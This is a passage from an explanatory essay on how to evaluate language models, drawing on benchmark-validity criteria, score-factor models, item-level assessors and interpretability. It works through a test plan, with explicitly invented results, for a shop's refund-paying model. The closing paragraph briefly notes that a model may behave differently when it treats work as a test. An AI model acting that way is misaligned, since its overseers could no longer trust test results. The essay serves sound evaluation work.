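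6. Report sample sizes and uncertainty.
7. Analyse the errors, to see whether models fail for reasons unrelated to the phenomenon.
8. Justify the link between the test and the claim, including its relevance to real use.

They apply this list to GSM8K and judge it generally valid for measuring performance on school mathematics problems, but less convincing as evidence of logical reasoning in general. GSM8K's designers reported no error analysis, and the score doesn't show how much of the difficulty comes from reading and how much from reasoning.

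The recommendations would make it easier to tell what a score covers. The review doesn't test whether benchmarks that follow them better predict performance in use, and a designer could follow most of them and still build a test that has little to do with the shop.

### Separating ability from size and error

Scores on several benchmarks may support a better forecast than any single score, because the quirks of one test can cancel out those of another. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, a master's thesis, tries to extract the underlying abilities with a statistical model. It uses the scores of 4,395 openly available language models on 19 multiple-choice tasks, all from one benchmark, BIG-Bench Hard. The tasks include spotting sarcasm and keeping track of objects that people swap.

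The statistical model has two parts:

ability k = wₖ × log(number of parameters) + remainder

transformed score on task i = Σₖ (Lᵢₖ × ability k) + errorᵢ

wₖ sets how fast ability k grows with model size, and the remainder allows two models of the same size to differ in ability. Lᵢₖ is how much task i depends on ability k. The error term accounts for anything specific to one task, such as a confusing answer format, so that it doesn't distort the estimates of ability.

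The transformation adjusts for guessing and stretches the top of the scale. Apart from some scaling, it turns a score s on a task with guessing rate c into log((s − c)/(1 − s)). On a task with five answer options, a rise from 90% to 95% counts about three times as much as a rise from 60% to 65%.

A standard analysis without the size term or the transformation found one dominant factor, which accounted for 72% of the variation the tasks shared. The thesis treats this factor as largely a stand-in for model size. With both included, the three largest factors accounted for 41%, 36% and 14%. But transforming the scores without including the size term produced almost the same split, so the transformation alone may explain the change.

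The thesis left out one task at a time and estimated each model's abilities from the other 18. It then used the lowest 80% of scores on the missing task to work out how performance on it depended on those abilities, and predicted the top 20%. The average squared error was 1.156, compared with 3.561 for predictions from model size alone, which were worse on all 19 tasks. These errors are on the transformed scale, so they don't translate directly into percentage points.

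The thesis also compared its method with an existing one that estimates abilities without separating out error or model size. The existing method had an average error of 1.473, and the new one beat it on 12 of the 19 tasks. The difference isn't statistically significant (p = 0.637). That test doesn't account for both methods predicting the same tasks, but a paired test on the published errors isn't significant either (p ≈ 0.18). About 70% of the total advantage comes from a single task, on which both methods did badly.

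The thesis gives good evidence that scores on other tasks improve a forecast based on size, but only weak evidence that its own method of using them is the best. To apply that method to a new task, a tester would also need many other models' results on that task, which the shop doesn't have for Canadian refunds. Even with those results, the shop could forecast only the model's average accuracy, not which emails it is likely to get wrong.

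### Predicting success item by item

Zhou and colleagues forecast individual answers by rating what each question demands. They wrote 18 scales for demands such as logical reasoning, attention and knowledge of the natural sciences. Each scale runs from 0, for no demand, to 5 or more. A question about where someone will look for a marble that was moved behind her back might rate 4 for understanding other minds and 0 for quantitative reasoning.

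GPT-4o used the scales to rate 16,108 questions from 20 benchmarks. Five people rated a sample and resolved their disagreements, and GPT-4o's ratings agreed well with theirs. The researchers then trained a separate program, called an assessor, for each of 15 language models to predict whether that model would answer a question correctly. Each assessor's only inputs were the 18 ratings and a measure of how hard the answer was to guess.

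The ratings help explain why a model can score very differently on tests with the same label. One small reasoning model got 90.5% on GSM8K, 61.8% on the easy part of a set of olympiad problems, 13.3% on the hard part, and 59.1% on GPQA's science questions. People describe all four as tests of reasoning, but the hard olympiad problems demand much more reasoning, and GPQA also demands a lot of scientific knowledge.

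Zhou and colleagues also used the ratings to check whether benchmarks measure what their designers claim. To pass, a benchmark's questions had to vary widely in the claimed demands and be low in all others. None of the 20 benchmarks met both conditions. Questions from a Chinese civil service exam, for example, are supposed to test logical reasoning, but they varied more in how much knowledge of applied and social science they required. The researchers chose the thresholds themselves, and looser ones would let more benchmarks pass.

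An assessor's score is how often it gave a higher chance of success to a question the model got right than to one it got wrong. A forecaster who knew only the model's average accuracy would give every question the same chance and score 0.50, the same as guessing. The assessors averaged 0.84 on questions from benchmarks they had trained on, 0.81 on new tasks and 0.75 on new benchmarks. Their predicted chances were also close to the actual success rates, differing by an average of 1 percentage point on familiar benchmarks and 4 on new ones.

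Another assessor, a language model fine-tuned to read the questions directly, also scored 0.84 but fell to 0.79 on new tasks and much further on new benchmarks. It had probably learned features of the questions that predicted success only in the benchmarks it was trained on, so assessors can rely on shortcuts just as the models they assess do.

An assessor with a figure of 0.75 is useful but not reliable. Suppose the shop's model gets 10% of emails wrong, and clerks check the 20% an assessor ranks as riskiest. If the assessor's scores for right and wrong decisions follow bell curves of equal width, the clerks would catch about half of the mistakes. They would catch nearly two-thirds if the figure were 0.84, and only a fifth if they chose the emails at random.

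The assessors' results are weaker where the shop would most need them. Zhou and colleagues report that moving from familiar to new benchmarks lowered the figure by 0.05 to 0.11 for models that reason in writing before answering, but by only 0.01 to 0.06 for the others. They suggest this is because the 20 benchmarks cover few of the possible combinations of demands and contain too few questions hard enough to make strong models fail. The strongest model they tested was OpenAI's o1, and even fewer of the questions would be hard for today's models.

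"New" here also means new to the assessor, but the same public benchmarks may be in the language models' training data. One of the scales tries to allow for this by rating how unusual a question is, but that rating is a guess about what the training data contains.

Difficulty ratings would also miss many failures that come from unintended rules a model has learned. An invalid claim with a photograph attached needs no more reasoning or knowledge than the same claim without one, so both would get almost the same ratings. An assessor would predict success on both, but a model that approves claims with photographs would get the first one wrong. Zhou and colleagues hope others will add scales for safety and for systems that take actions, which their ratings don't yet cover.

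### Looking inside the model

Two models can give the same answers for different reasons, so some researchers want to examine those reasons directly through interpretability, the study of what happens inside a model as it produces an answer. In *Rigorous Interpretation Is a Form of Evaluation*, Lee, Liu and colleagues (2026) argue that interpretability could do three things that output scores do badly: locate the cause of a known failure, expose a faulty rule behind correct answers, and predict failures that no test has yet shown.

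They make this conditional on three standards for claims about a model's inner workings. A claim must be falsifiable, meaning that some experiment could prove it wrong. It must be reproducible, holding across repeated analyses and altered inputs. It must also be predictive, specifying in advance how the model will behave under new conditions.

Lee and colleagues explain the difficulty with an invented example from translation. A translator working into Spanish must choose a gender for "the doctor", and a model uses the masculine. Researchers find a neuron, a small unit inside the model, that causes this. In the training data, every doctor is male and every man is a doctor, so the neuron might respond to doctors, which would suggest a bias, or to men. Observing it on more sentences of the same kind would never show which. The researchers need sentences where only one of the two is present,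 such as one about a woman who is a doctor.

The shop would have the same problem if nearly every customer with broken goods had attached a photo, because a neuron that was active for those emails might respond to the damage or to the photo. The shop would still need to test unusual inputs, but looking inside the model may help it choose them. If a neuron seems to respond to photos, for example, the shop has good reason to test emails with irrelevant photos.

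Lee and colleagues describe a model that judged knee arthritis from X-rays using concepts that medical experts had chosen. When experts corrected the model's concepts, its predictions improved significantly. But such concepts have to be chosen for each task and don't carry over easily to another.

Other findings have failed on unfamiliar data. Researchers studying a chat model used text formatted as conversations to find a feature, or pattern of internal activity, that appeared to represent refusing harmful requests. The feature did not generalise when they gave the same model ordinary text from the web. Strengthening or weakening such features to steer a model also works on some inputs and fails on others.

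Lee and colleagues judge four families of methods by their three standards, and none meets all of them.

| Method | How it works | Falsifiable | Reproducible | Predictive |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sparse autoencoders | Separate internal activity into many features, with few active at once | Maybe | No | Maybe |
| Concept bottleneck models | Make the model decide by way of concepts that experts chose | Yes | Maybe | No |
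| Attention | Looks at how much weight the model gives to each part of the input | No | No | No |
| Probing | Trains a small program to detect information in the internal activity | Maybe | Yes | Maybe |

Their paper argues for what interpretability could become and reports no new experiment. The verdicts in the table are broad judgements about families of methods, so a particular study may do better or worse. For now, it is best to treat a finding about a model's inner workings as a hypothesis to test on the model's behaviour. The shop may not be able to obtain such a finding, because companies that sell access to a model over the internet usually don't let customers look inside it.

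### A test plan for the refund model

Suppose the shop wants to let its model pay refunds in Britain, Ireland and Canada without a clerk. The plan starts with a written claim that the results could prove wrong:

"Over the next three months, on English emails asking for a refund on one order, the model will make the wrong payment decision less than 2% of the time in each kind of case we test. This applies to the current policy, payment tool and harness."

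The shop judges the model's payment decisions by the payment records, regardless of what the model wrote to the customer. Setting the claim before the test prevents the shop from lowering the target after seeing the results, or from counting a correct explanation followed by a wrong payment as a success. The claim could still be false, and it doesn't cover emails in French or requests about several orders.

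The shop then chooses several kinds of shift, each to test a different way the model could fail. The table shows invented results for 300 independent cases of each kind. The last column gives the highest failure rate consistent with the result at 95% confidence.

| Test cases | What failures could reveal | Failures | Upper bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recent British emails | Errors on familiar requests | 0 | 1.0% |
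| Claims written by people in Canada | Reliance on British wording or products | 2 | 2.1% |
| Old claims with a new date or price that reverses the decision | Remembered decisions | 1 | 1.6% |
| Claims in four wordings, all of which must succeed | Sensitivity to wording | 3 | 2.6% |
| Invalid claims with irrelevant photographs | The photograph shortcut | 21 | 9.9% |

Pooling the results would be a serious mistake because it would hide the model's 7% failure rate on invalid claims with photographs, and a fraudster could attach a photograph to every claim. The pooled failure rate is only 1.8% (27 of 1,500 cases), which appears to meet the target. The Canadian result is inconclusive, since two failures in 300 are slightly too many to rule out a rate of 2%. If the shop wants 95% confidence that all five bounds hold at once, it has to widen them. The bound for zero failures, for example, rises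 from 1.0% to 1.5%.

The developers could retrain the model on claims with irrelevant photographs and repeat the test. They would then have prepared for photographs, so the shop should also test an irrelevant feature that they haven't seen, such as a forwarded receipt for another product. Passing all these tests would rule out frequent failures of the kinds tested. The model could still fail on a shift that nobody thought of, or on the real Canadian emails, which may differ from the ones people wrote for the test.

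Next, the shop probes the rule in more than one form, as the puzzle researchers did when they asked models to use one rule in five ways. For each of a set of claims, it asks the model to do four things in separate conversations:

- Decide the claim and name the fact that settles it.
- Judge whether a clerk's decision on the same claim was right.
- Find the smallest change to the facts that would reverse the decision.
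- Handle the claim with a test copy of the payment tool, while the customer keeps pleading.

The shop should also test the model on pairs of emails that differ in only one fact. Adding a photograph of a kettle to a claim about a late delivery should not change the decision, while changing the purchase date from 29 days ago to 31 should. If the model cites the 30-day limit correctly but pays both claims in the second pair, its stated rule isn't the one that controls its payments. Consistent results would make such a mismatch unlikely in similar cases, but the model could still be using a rule that depends on something the shop never varied, such as the first digit of the order number.

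Finally, the shop checks its predictions against real emails. It first writes down how many mistakes it expects in each group, using the earlier tests or an assessor like those Zhou and colleagues built. Then, for a month, the model handles incoming emails and prepares the payments, but a clerk has to approve each one. For a random sample of 1,000 of these emails, another clerk decides the claim without seeing the model's decision. These results are invented too.

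| Group | Emails in sample | Predicted mistakes | Actual mistakes |
|---|---|---|---|
| New claims from Britain and Ireland | 700 | 7 | 6 |
| New claims from Canada | 250 | 10 | 11 |
| Follow-ups to an earlier complaint | 50 | 2 | 12 |

Overall accuracy is 97.1%, only one point below the predicted 98.1%. But the model got 24% of the follow-ups wrong, six times as many as the shop expected and far more than chance would explain. None of the earlier tests had included a customer writing again about a complaint the shop had already handled, so they could easily have missed this problem. The shop can send follow-ups to a clerk while the developers look for the cause. The forecast for Canadian claims was accurate, but their 4.4% failure rate is above the 2% target, so those claims should also stay with a clerk for now.

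A trial with real emails largely removes doubt about whether the test cases resembled actual requests, and makes the model less likely to treat the work as a test. It doesn't cover next year's policy, or fraudsters who change their methods once they learn that no clerk is checking. It also can't rule out rare mistakes. Even if the model had made none in the sample of 1,000, its failure rate could still be 0.3%, or 30 mistakes in a month with 10,000 emails. The shop can reduce the cost of those mistakes by setting its payment software to block any refund above £100 until a clerk approves it, which works whatever rule the model has learned.
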